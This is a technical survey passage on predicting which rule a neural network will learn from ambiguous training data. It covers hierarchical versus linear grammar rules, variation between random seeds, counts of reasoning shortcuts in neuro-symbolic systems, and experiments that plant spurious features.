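For English questions, researchers can name both competing rules before training. The hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front, so "The dog that can't swim can run" becomes "Can the dog that can't swim run?" A linear rule that moves the first auxiliary would produce "Can't the dog that swim can run?" Both rules give the right question for "The dog can chase the cat that can't swim." If training includes only examples like this one, the linear rule is a shortcut, and its proxy is the position of the auxiliary.

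McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks on such ambiguous questions. The table shows the median percentage of cases, over 100 runs, in which the networks moved the main auxiliary when the two rules disagreed. The GRU is a type of recurrent network that engineers often treat as interchangeable with the LSTM.

| Network | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
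| Simple recurrent network | Failed to learn the task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Part of the difference between the GRU and the LSTM comes from the range of values each can hold in its state, which has no obvious link to grammar. A GRU keeps these values between −1 and 1, while some values in an LSTM can grow without limit, making it easier for the LSTM to count positions. When McCoy and colleagues added a similar bound to the LSTM with attention by position, its score rose from 5% to 43%.

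A sequential GRU and a network built around each sentence's parse tree could both learn either rule when the training examples clearly supported it, so the rules they could express don't explain their different preferences. When the examples were ambiguous, only the tree network preferred the hierarchical rule both when forming questions and on a second task, making verbs agree with their subjects.

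Knowing the architecture is not always enough either. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers had a strong bias towards linear rules. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) found that this bias depended on the training objective. Transformers trained to predict every word, including those of the original sentence, followed the hierarchical rule on about 75% of the test questions. Of the five objectives compared, only this one consistently favoured hierarchical rules across five tasks.

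### Comparing grammars before training

Ahuja and colleagues proposed an explanation that doesn't require training a network. It compares grammars G by their probability given the training data D:

p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) · p(G)

The prior, p(G), is lower for grammars with more symbols and rules. The likelihood, p(D | G), measures how well the grammar fits the data. A complicated grammar can therefore have a higher posterior probability than a simpler one only if it fits the data much better.

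They applied this to verb agreement, where the linear rule is that the verb agrees with the nearest noun. They wrote a hierarchical grammar and a linear one, and built the training data from sentence types that both can produce. A sentence type is a sequence of word classes, such as determiner, singular noun, verb. For comparison, they added a grammar that lists the sentence types and one that allows any word class to follow any other. The table gives the logarithms of the probabilities, so the number closest to zero represents the highest probability.

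| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Likelihood, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the linear grammar fits slightly better than the hierarchical one, but it needs 63 rules instead of 38, so the hierarchical grammar scores better overall. With 12 types, the any-order grammar, which contains neither agreement rule, scores best.

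The transformers accordingly made the main verb agree with its subject almost every time after training on 120 types, but only about half the time after training on 12, which shows no preference for either rule. Ahuja and colleagues also checked whether the transformers were using another shortcut, making every verb agree with the first noun. That shortcut would get every main verb right, but it gets all the verbs right in only 33% of sentences, and the transformers did much better than that.

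Two datasets are little evidence for a general method, and Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation. The calculation scores grammars on whole sentences, so it applies only to networks that learn to predict whole sentences. A forecaster must know the training objective to use it, so it belongs at level 3.

### Different seeds, different rules

The training data for the question task also include sentences that the network must copy unchanged. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, varied only these sentences and trained transformers from 50 random seeds on each version. None of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule when no copied sentence had a clause between the subject and its verb, but the runs strongly favoured the rule when every copied sentence had one.

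With a mixture of both kinds, the outcome depended on the random seed. Some runs kept switching between rules during training. Those that stabilized scored either 0% or 100% on questions where the rules disagree. All runs scored 100% on new questions of the kind they had trained on.

One network can contain both rules. Ahuja and colleagues studied a partly trained transformer that followed the hierarchical rule 30% of the time, and found one subset of attention heads that followed it every time and another that never did.

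Other tasks show similar variation:

- *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports near-perfect addition of 100-digit numbers in some runs, but results that varied widely with the initial weights and the order of the data.
- *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes image models that started from identical pretrained weights and differed only in the order of their training examples. For the two best combinations of model and training set, one or two of the five runs did much worse than the rest on all three tests with unfamiliar images.

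In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied how variation between random seeds changes with model size. They trained transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. One-layer networks never generalized, however wide they were. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, although a single seed followed across sizes could show a sudden jump in performance.

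They found a similar split when they reset the last layers of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and retrained it 80 times on news text and multiple-choice questions. In some runs the model learned to give valid answers, and in others it scored close to zero. A model three times the size learned to answer in every run on the same data.

A forecast that gives a single accuracy can be badly wrong in these cases even if it gets the average right. If half the runs score 95% and half score 5%, the average is 50%, and a forecast of 50% is wrong by 45 points for every run. A better forecast gives the probability that a run will succeed and the accuracy to expect if it does.

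The same problem affects how researchers test forecasts. Delétang and colleagues reported the best of ten seeds, which shows whether an architecture can learn a task at all. If only one run in five succeeds, the best of ten will still be a success about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A reported failure is therefore stronger evidence about an ordinary run than a reported success. Forecasts for large models are harder to test, because a company may train each model only once. A single run can't show whether a forecast of 70% was accurate, so researchers would have to score it together with many others.

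## Counting the unintended solutions a specification allows

Many rules fit any finite training set, usually too many to list. For one class of systems, though, the number of rules is finite, and a computer can count them before training.

### Networks with written rules

A *neuro-symbolic* system has two parts. A neural network, the *concept extractor*, turns a raw input such as an image into a few named concepts. Fixed logical rules, called the *knowledge*, then turn the concepts into a label. In a standard driving example, the concepts are "red light", "green light" and "pedestrian", and the knowledge is that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Engineers usually train the network on the labels alone, because annotating every concept in every image is expensive.

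Suppose the network reports "red light" whenever a pedestrian is in the road. The car still stops, so the label is correct and training doesn't fix the mistake. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, analysed such *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a network assigns the wrong meanings to its internal concepts but still gets every training label right. In their example, engineers reuse this network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, and the ambulance drives on when a pedestrian is in the road.

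With the original rules, the car in this example chooses the right action in every possible scene, so no test of its labels can reveal the confusion. The confusion causes harm when someone reuses the concepts with new rules or relies on them to explain a decision. Other reasoning shortcuts give wrong labels on combinations of concepts missing from training.

### The formula

Let g be the true concepts in an input and β(g) the label that the knowledge assigns to them. A *concept map* α describes what the extractor reports, so α(g) is its output when the truth is g. The intended map is α(g) = g. Marconato and colleagues count the maps that reproduce every training label:

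N = Σ_{α ∈ A} 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data]

Here A is the set of maps the extractor could learn, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The intended map always satisfies the condition, so the number of reasoning shortcuts is N − 1.

The formula rests on two assumptions. The input must determine the true concepts, which fails if a van hides the pedestrian. The knowledge must also give exactly one label for each combination of concepts, which fails if two actions are equally correct.

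The formula covers only extractors that always give the same output for the same concepts. An extractor could also mix several maps, for example by reporting a pedestrian as a red light half the time. For systems based on probabilistic logic, Marconato and colleagues proved that under the same assumptions every such solution is a mixture of maps already in the count, so if N = 1, the intended map is the only solution.

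### Counting by hand

Exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits is parity for strings of length two. The label is 1 if exactly one bit is 1. Suppose each input shows two handwritten bits and the same extractor reads both of them, one at a time. There are only four possible maps:

| Map | Label for 00 | Label for 01 | Label for 10 | Label for 11 | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→0, 1→1 (intended) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
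| 0→1, 1→0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0→0, 1→0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0→1, 1→1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Two maps fit, and one of them is unintended. More data wouldn't help, because training already includes all four combinations.

The number rises if the extractor reads both bits together. It can then map each of the four combinations to any of the four combinations, which gives 256 maps. To keep the labels right, 00 and 11 must each go to 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 must each go to 01 or 10. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 maps, 15 of them unintended. In general, each label shared by M combinations multiplies the count by M^M when training covers them all. For three bits, each label has four combinations, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps fit. If a shared extractor reads the three bits one at a time, only the intended map fits, because flipping all three bits changes the parity.

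The number of unintended solutions depends on the training examples as much as on the extractor. Suppose one shared extractor is again used, this time for sums of the digits 0 to 3, and is trained only on 0 + 1 = 1 and 2 + 3 = 5. Only 0 and 1 add to 1, and only 2 and 3 add to 5, so the extractor can read each pair correctly or swap it. Four maps therefore fit, and three of them are unintended. Adding the example 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the intended map. If the extractor read 0 as 1, it would have to read 2 as 1, and then 2 + 3 = 5 would require reading 3 as 4, which isn't one of the digits. It must therefore read 0 as 0 and 2 as 2, which also fixes how it reads 1 and 3.

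This result depends on which concepts the extractor can output. If it can output any digit from 0 to 9, twelve maps fit the first two examples, and two of those fit all three. The unintended map sends 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 0, 1 and 4.

Counting by hand makes it easy to miss a map. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that must give both the sum and the product of two digits, trained on the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2. Four maps fit, because swapping 4 with 5, 2 with 3, or both changes neither the sums nor the products, but the paper concludes that only the intended map fits.

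### Counting with a solver

Checking every map soon becomes impossible, because four bits read together allow 16¹⁶ maps, or about 18 billion billion. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced countrss, a tool that avoids checking each map by expressing the problem in logic.

The tool represents a map as a table of 0s and 1s that records the reported value for each true value. It then writes a logical formula requiring the table to be a proper map and to reproduce every training label. Each solution of the formula is one such map. Counting the solutions is a standard problem called *model counting*, for which fast solvers exist. The tool needs the knowledge and the combinations of concepts in the training data, but no images or network.

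The solver can give the exact count for small tasks. For larger ones, it gives an estimate that lies within a chosen margin of the true count with a chosen probability. This guarantee applies only to maps in which each reported concept depends on a single true concept. Without that restriction, the formula would be far too large for current solvers.

Bortolotti and colleagues demonstrated the tool on two three-bit rules, AND and XOR. AND gives the label 1 only if all three bits are 1, and XOR is again parity.

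| Training data | Maps that fit AND | Maps that fit XOR |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| One example with label 1 | 48 | 192 |
| One example with label 0 | 336 | 192 |

They call all of these maps shortcuts, but the counts include the intended map. For example, the six maps for AND with full data are the six ways of matching three bits to three concept names, and one is correct. Because of the restriction, the tool also counts only 24 of the 65,536 maps that fit three-bit XOR when the extractor reads the bits together.

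A count that allows every possible map is a level 2 forecast because it uses the knowledge and the training data. A count that assumes an extractor that is shared or handles concepts separately is level 3 because it also uses information about the architecture. Both counts use which combinations occur in the training examples, but not how often.

The accompanying benchmarks, called rsbench, show how far labels and concepts can come apart after training. Bortolotti and colleagues scored both with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes false detections and missed ones. For DeepProbLog, a system that combines a neural network with probabilistic logic, the averages over ten runs were:

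| Task | F1 on labels | F1 on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Simulated driving scenes | 0.80 | 0.49 |

When the researchers switched the driving task to ambulance rules, DeepProbLog's score on labels fell from 0.80 to 0.62. An ordinary network without built-in rules fell further, from 0.93 to 0.47, so a drop on this test isn't enough to diagnose a reasoning shortcut.

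### Detecting and repairing shortcuts

Often a designer only needs to know whether any unintended map exists. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat this as a constraint satisfaction problem in which the designer wants the intended map to be the only solution. Their method uses a solver for answer set programming, a form of logic programming suited to listing all solutions. It first checks that the intended map satisfies the constraints, then excludes that map and searches for others. If an exhaustive search finds none, the intended map is unique among the maps considered. Otherwise the solver lists the alternatives, which show the designer which concepts a network might confuse.

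A simpler test is to swap two concepts in the intended map and see whether the constraints still hold. Takemura and colleagues show that this can miss shortcuts. Suppose three outputs must each be one more than the output before, counting modulo 3, and the intended values are 0, 1, 2. Swapping any two of these values breaks a constraint, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 satisfy them all.

Their repair procedure picks an unintended map, finds an output where it differs from the intended map, and adds a constraint that fixes this output to its intended value. It repeats this until no unintended map is left. For example, suppose four outputs have the intended values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the outer two must add up to 3, as must the inner two. If each value may appear only once, eight maps fit. Fixing the second output at 1 also fixes the third at 2, which leaves two maps. Fixing the first output at 0 then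 leaves only the intended map. In practice, fixing an output means giving the network labelled examples of that concept, so this task would need labels for two of its four outputs.

Takemura and colleagues tested both procedures on versions of eight rsbench tasks. The counts below exclude the intended map, and the solver stopped counting at 10,000. A one-to-one map uses each concept exactly once.

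| Task | Outputs | Unintended maps | Unintended one-to-one maps | Constraints added by repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of some digits from 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Systems of equations | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Coloured shapes, reduced version | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| Matching objects in 3D scenes | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | Failed |
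| Real driving scenes | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| Simulated driving scenes | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | Failed |

Detection took about half a second or less on every task. Repair required fixing only a few outputs on the arithmetic and XOR tasks, but all 21 on the real driving scenes, which amounts to labelling every concept.

The two failures are puzzling. Each step fixes an output that was not yet settled, so the procedure should finish within 8 steps on the 3D scenes and 21 on the simulated driving scenes, well under the limit of 100. Takemura and colleagues relate the failure on simulated driving to their proof that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. But that proof concerns only the smallest repair, and fixing every output is always a valid repair, even if it isn't the smallest.

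The large counts are also weak evidence about the original datasets. For the last four tasks in the table, Takemura and colleagues replaced the training data with two to eight examples they had made themselves. The real driving dataset has 16,082 training examples, which could rule out many of the maps that fit eight examples.

### From a count to a risk

If N = 1, a network that meets the assumptions and fits the training labels perfectly must have learned the intended concepts. If N is larger, a reasoning shortcut is possible, but the formula does not give the probability that training will produce one.

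The 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues allow a rough check of the formula. They trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system on three-bit XOR and on sums of two handwritten digits, with every combination in the training data. For each kind, they kept 30 runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Some extractors read all the concepts together, and others handled each one separately. The table compares the share of runs that learned a reasoning shortcut with the formula's N. For the separate case, N assumes one shared extractor, as the paper suggests.

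| Task and extractor | N | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, together | 65,536 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| XOR, separate | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sums, together | more than 10⁷⁸ | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Sums, separate | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The forecasts for N = 1 were right every time. For sums read together, however, N is a very poor guide to how often training finds the intended map. About one in 30 DeepProbLog runs found it, as did about one in six runs with Semantic Loss, which penalises breaking the rules during training. If training picked at random among the more than 10⁷⁸ maps, almost no run would find the intended one, so training must favour some maps heavily over others. The three systems also failed at different rates, although N was the same for all of them.

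Bortolotti and colleagues ran a closer test, training DeepProbLog on four-bit XOR with a separate extractor for each bit. Eight maps fit, because the labels stay right if an even number of the extractors flip their bit. One map flips none, six flip two, and one flips all four. Over five runs, the system got 99% of labels right but only 51% of concepts, with a standard deviation of 6 points for concepts. Every run probably flipped two bits, since a mix of runs that flipped none and runs that flipped all four would have produced scores near 100% and 0%, and a much larger spread. Bortolotti and colleagues took the average of about 50% as a sign that training had no preference between the intended map and the unintended one. A random choice among the eight maps would flip two bits in all five runs about 24% of the time, so the experiment can't distinguish random choice from a preference for flipping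 two.

Counting only one-to-one maps can leave out shortcuts that networks learn. For sums of two even or two odd digits, this restriction reduces the number of unintended maps from 35 to one. When Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on this task, it used only about half of the ten digit labels, so it must have given different digits the same label, which no one-to-one map does.

The formula also gives every map the same weight, whether it confuses two rare concepts or scrambles all of them, and it describes only perfect fits, while real networks make some errors. In their 2026 survey, Marconato and colleagues describe a theorem by Kaifu Wang, Efthymia Tsamoura and Dan Roth that covers imperfect networks with a shared extractor. It applies if an input that repeats one concept k times has a different label for each concept, as with 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. When the error rate on labels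 is small, the error rate on concepts is at most proportional to the k-th root of the label error rate. For two digits, cutting the bound on concept errors by a factor of 10 requires cutting label errors by a factor of 100.

### Why few tasks come with logical knowledge

All of these methods require a list of concepts that fully determines the label and a rule connecting those concepts to the label. Both are easy to write down for addition. Nobody knows a complete list of visual concepts or an exact rule for recognising a cow in a photograph, which is largely why engineers train a network to do it. Researchers have annotated some image collections with concepts, such as the bird photographs in CUB200, but Bortolotti and colleagues point out that these collections come without logical knowledge and don't require logical reasoning.

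Real data may not meet the assumptions that counting requires, even when the rules are written down. The real driving scenes in rsbench have 21 annotated concepts and explicit traffic rules, but they are the benchmark's only task that countrss can't handle.

Even with an exact specification, concept maps can be counted only if the network has named concepts. The two-state automaton defines parity completely, but an ordinary transformer trained on parity has no layer in which a particular unit is supposed to mean "odd", so there is no set of concept maps to count. For this reason, Bortolotti and colleagues consider reasoning shortcuts not well defined for purely neural networks, though they still measure the quality of the concepts such networks learn.

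## Experiments with planted spurious features

For networks without named concepts or logical rules, experimenters can build training data in which every input has a core feature and a spurious feature, then check which of them the trained network uses.

### The common design

Waterbirds, a standard dataset of this kind, consists of pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. In a common version, 95% of the training images show a waterbird over water or a landbird over land. The other 5%, in which the bird and background don't match, form the *minority group*. A network that uses only the background gets 95% of the training images right and every minority image wrong.

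Experimenters vary how strongly the two features correlate and how hard each is to detect, then test the network on inputs where the features disagree. If the correlation is perfect, training includes no minority examples, so any reliance on one feature over the other must come from the learner, as with the stars and moons. If it is imperfect, a network that ignores the core feature loses some training accuracy, and experimenters can measure how much evidence it takes to change which feature the network relies on.

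A forecast also requires knowing beforehand which feature is easier to learn. Some researchers define difficulty in advance by a mathematical property of the feature, while others measure it on a model.

### Parities and staircases

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) uses strings of bits written as +1 and −1. The core feature depends on some of the bits, the spurious feature on others, and the rest are irrelevant. The two features agree in a fraction λ of the training examples, so they are uncorrelated at λ = 0.5 and perfectly correlated at λ = 1.

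In one version, both features are parities. With this notation, the parity of d bits is simply their product, and d is its *degree*. Parity is hard to learn partly because the answer is sensitive to every bit. In the other version, both features are *staircase functions*, which start from the sum

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_d

and give +1 if it is at least zero and −1 otherwise. A staircase function is therefore a vote among the parities of the first bit, the first two bits, and so on. For the bits +1, −1, +1, the terms are +1, −1 and −1, so the answer is −1. A network can climb a staircase one step at a time, because the first bit alone already helps to predict the answer. The time needed to learn a staircase grows polynomially with d, compared with exponentially for parity.

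Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on a constant supply of new examples and recorded how long each took to learn the core feature. Both simpler spurious features and stronger correlations slowed learning. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one delayed it substantially. Correlation strength made little difference up to a threshold, above which training time rose sharply. But the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at a correlation strength of λ = 0.99. When data was limited, the delay reduced final accuracy.

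Two formulas help explain these results. The first compares how strongly the initial gradient favours each feature's bits over the irrelevant ones. For parities of degree s (spurious) and c (core) on strings of n bits, the results of Qiu and colleagues imply that the ratio of spurious to core is roughly

(2λ − 1) · n^((c−s)/2)

up to a constant factor that depends on the degrees. For n = 50, λ = 0.9 and a core feature two degrees higher, this gives 40. The spurious feature therefore gets a large head start.

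The second formula gives the slowdown that follows. Suppose the network has learned to predict the label as well as possible from the spurious feature alone. It then assigns probability λ to the answer that this feature suggests. Its error is 1 − λ on the majority examples, which make up a fraction λ of the data, and λ on the rest, so the average error is 2λ(1 − λ). An untrained network that gives each answer probability one half has an average error of 0.5. The gradient towards the core feature shrinks in the same proportion, to 4λ(1 − λ) of what it would be without the spurious feature:

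| Share of examples where the features agree (λ) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining gradient towards the core feature | 100% | 96% | 75% | 36% | 4% |

The gradient barely changes at first and then falls steeply, much like the threshold in the experiments. Both formulas give level 3 forecasts, since they use the features, the correlation and the architecture. But they describe separate moments in training and rely on assumptions about what the network has learned by then.

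*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a complete training run for the simplest case, where the core feature is the XOR of two bits and the spurious feature is a single bit. Both features grow exponentially at first, but the single bit starts well ahead. Once it dominates, the majority examples produce almost no error, so XOR nearly stops growing. Researchers call this *gradient starvation*, where learning one predictive feature inhibits learning another (*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, 2026).

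LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the network reaches nearly 100% accuracy on the majority group and nearly 0% on the minority group, even with enough data to learn XOR on its own. The proof applies only when the minority share shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer. In simulations with a larger minority share, the network did learn XOR after a delay. In their idealized model of a single unit, reducing the minority share from 10% to 1% makes XOR take four to five times as long to overtake the spurious feature.

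The order of learning also matters for correcting shortcuts. Some methods train a first network briefly, treat its mistakes as the minority group, and give those examples more weight in a second run. This assumes that the network learns the spurious feature well before the core one. Qiu and colleagues found that this was true for parities of very different degree, but that networks learned two staircases at the same time. On the staircases, the examples these methods selected overlapped poorly with the true minority group. Of all the examples in at least one of the two sets, fewer than half were in both.

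### Cues that predict the label equally well

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks to sort images of simple objects into three classes, with colour, shape, scale and orientation each perfectly correlated with the class. They then tested the networks on new combinations of these cues to find out which cue each network had adopted. For example, if small objects, triangles and blue objects belonged to three different classes in training, the class a network assigned to a small blue triangle would show which cue it used.

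The fully connected network, convolutional network and vision transformer tested all relied on colour over the other cues. Their accuracy was near 100% when the researchers scored the answers by colour. When they scored by any other cue, accuracy was near chance for the fully connected network and the vision transformer. When they removed colour as a cue, the networks mostly used scale. On photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age. These rankings were stable over ten runs with different initial weights.

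Scimeca and colleagues explained the preferences by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They relied on an earlier theoretical result that the probability of getting a function f by choosing a network's weights at random is at most about

2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the function's complexity and a and b are constants. Complex functions must therefore be rare among random networks. This is only an upper limit, so it does not guarantee that every simple function is common, and training does not choose weights at random.

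No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) describes a common workaround, the *minimum description length* principle. The principle replaces arbitrary programs with a more limited encoding for rules, and picks the rule that minimizes its own length plus the length of the data given the rule.

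Scimeca and colleagues used a different substitute, the number of parameters in the smallest convolutional network that could memorize each cue. This was about 1,200 for colour, 4,600 for scale, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. The ranking closely matched the networks' preferences, but four cues can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a close match could arise by chance. They also did not report estimates for the face photographs. Their theory treats complexity as a property of the cue, but they estimated it by training networks on each cue separately, which in practice makes this a level 5 method.

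### The neural tangent kernel

When a network learns from one picture of a waterbird, its answers on other pictures change too. The *neural tangent kernel* measures how strongly two inputs are linked in this way. For inputs x and x′, it is

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where f(x) is the network's output and ∇f(x) lists how much a small change in each weight would affect that output. If the same weights matter for both inputs, the kernel is large, and correcting the answer on one input also shifts the answer on the other. The kernel usually changes during training. In the limit of an infinitely wide network it stays fixed, so its initial value determines the whole course of training.

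The kernel's values for all pairs of training examples form a matrix. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of answers across the training set that the network learns independently of the others. With squared error, the remaining error in pattern i after time t is

e^(−ηκᵢt)

times its initial size, where η is the learning rate and κᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue. Patterns with larger eigenvalues disappear from the error sooner, which means that the network learns them faster. *Eigenfunctions* are the equivalent for a continuous distribution of inputs. So if the leading eigenfunctions mostly separate water from land backgrounds, a forecaster should expect the network to learn the background before the bird.

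Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, worked this out for linear networks, whose kernel is just the dot product of the two inputs. They assumed that the data form clusters, with large clusters for the majority examples and small ones for the minority. When the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the eigenvalue for the direction of cluster k, and the size of the weight w_k that the trained network gives that direction, are

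κ_k = σ² + π_k m_k²  and  w_k = π_k m_k / (σ² + π_k m_k²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters.

For example, suppose one cluster has 95% of the data and another has 5%, both at distance 1 and with a variance of 0.1. The eigenvalues are 1.05 and 0.15, so the network learns the majority direction seven times as fast. After training, the weights are about 0.90 and 0.33. If the variance were almost zero, both weights would be close to 1, and the imbalance would disappear by the end of training. In this model, the shortcut therefore persists because of the variance within the clusters.

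*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also uses the kernel to prove that, for a simplified data model, a network learns a frequent and strong spurious feature faster than the core feature early in training.

Lim and colleagues also tested the idea on a pretrained image network, by measuring how closely different labellings of the training images aligned with the leading eigenvectors of its kernel. The shortcut labels aligned more closely than the true ones, both on Waterbirds and a dataset of celebrity faces. They had found the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on test images, so this was not a forecast. They also acknowledge that eigenvalues can be a poor guide to the final network. Moving a cluster's centre further from zero speeds up learning but can reduce the final weight of the cluster's direction.

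### Comparing depths

Some researchers instead measure how easily a model learns each feature. In *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics*, Murali, Yu and colleagues (2023) used *prediction depth*, the number of layers a network needs before its answer settles. To find it, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations and looked for the first layer after which the classifiers' answers no longer changed.

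They then stacked two pictures in each image. The bottom picture was the core feature, and the top one was a spurious feature that always matched the label in training. For the test, they blanked out the top picture, so a network that had ignored the core feature would be right about half the time.

| Spurious feature (average depth) | Core feature (average depth) | Accuracy on core feature alone |
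|---|---|---|
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Coats and dresses (3.9) | 99% |
| Digits 0 and 1 (2.2) | Coats and dresses (3.9) | 51% |
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Two Japanese characters (5.0) | 98% |
| Digits 0 and 1 (2.2) | Two Japanese characters (5.0) | 50% |
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Digits 0 and 1 (2.2) | 99.5% |
| White patch on one of two characters (1.1) | Digits 0 and 1 (2.2) | 69% |

The networks relied on the spurious feature only when it had the lower depth. In the last row, accuracy varied widely among the four runs, so some networks probably learned more about the digits than others. Murali and colleagues conclude that a spurious correlation is a potential shortcut only if the spurious feature is easier for the model than the core feature.

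### Extractability and evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, asked how much contrary evidence a model needs before it gives up a spurious feature. To measure how easy a feature is to extract, they trained a classifier to detect it, using increasing amounts of data, and added up the classifier's prediction errors in bits. The total is small if the classifier becomes accurate with little data. The *relative extractability* of the core feature is the spurious feature's total divided by the core feature's total, so a higher value means that the core feature is easier to extract relative to the spurious one.

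In the first experiment, an LSTM was trained on sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, the two features were about equally easy to extract, and the network learned the right rule even if only 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the spurious rule by containing a 2 without a 1. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, extracting it took about a thousand times as many bits as extracting the spurious feature, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the training examples contradicted the spurious rule.

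The next experiments used 20 datasets of English sentences. In one, the task was to judge whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of contradictory examples with which a model became almost perfect. The rank correlation between this share and relative extractability was −0.82 for the language model BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, so models tended to need a smaller share of contradictory examples when the core feature was relatively easier to extract. These are level 5 forecasts because measuring extractability requires training runs, although each run involves only one feature.

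Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turned the same kind of measurement into a forecast of when a network will switch features. They assume that the learner chooses the rule p with the lowest value of

L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode a label because the rule is imperfect. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits and a digit-shape rule 1,100, but the colour rule costs 0.5 bits more per example. The learner should switch from colour to shape at 2,000 examples, where the saving of 1,000 bits covers the longer description.

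Marty and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's colour and a small watermark also correlated with the answer. They estimated L(p) by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative. Across the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched more gradually than the theory predicted, because they could combine features.

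More data did not always help, because with enough examples, networks switched from using the digit's shape to using the watermarks, which were harder to memorize but predicted the training labels better. Increasing the number of distinct watermarks delayed this second switch. A forecaster who considers only simple proxies would miss this kind of shortcut.

### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, which is how often it gives the right label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They made a feature more available by amplifying its signal, or less available by passing it through several random nonlinear layers before it reached the network.

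Some reliance on a spurious feature may be justified, if combining it with the core feature gives the best predictions. To allow for this, Hermann and colleagues calculated the statistically optimal classifier and counted only reliance beyond that classifier's as *shortcut bias*. Even when the core feature was right 90% of the time, networks could rely more on a less accurate spurious feature if it was amplified enough. This bias increased with the number of layers.

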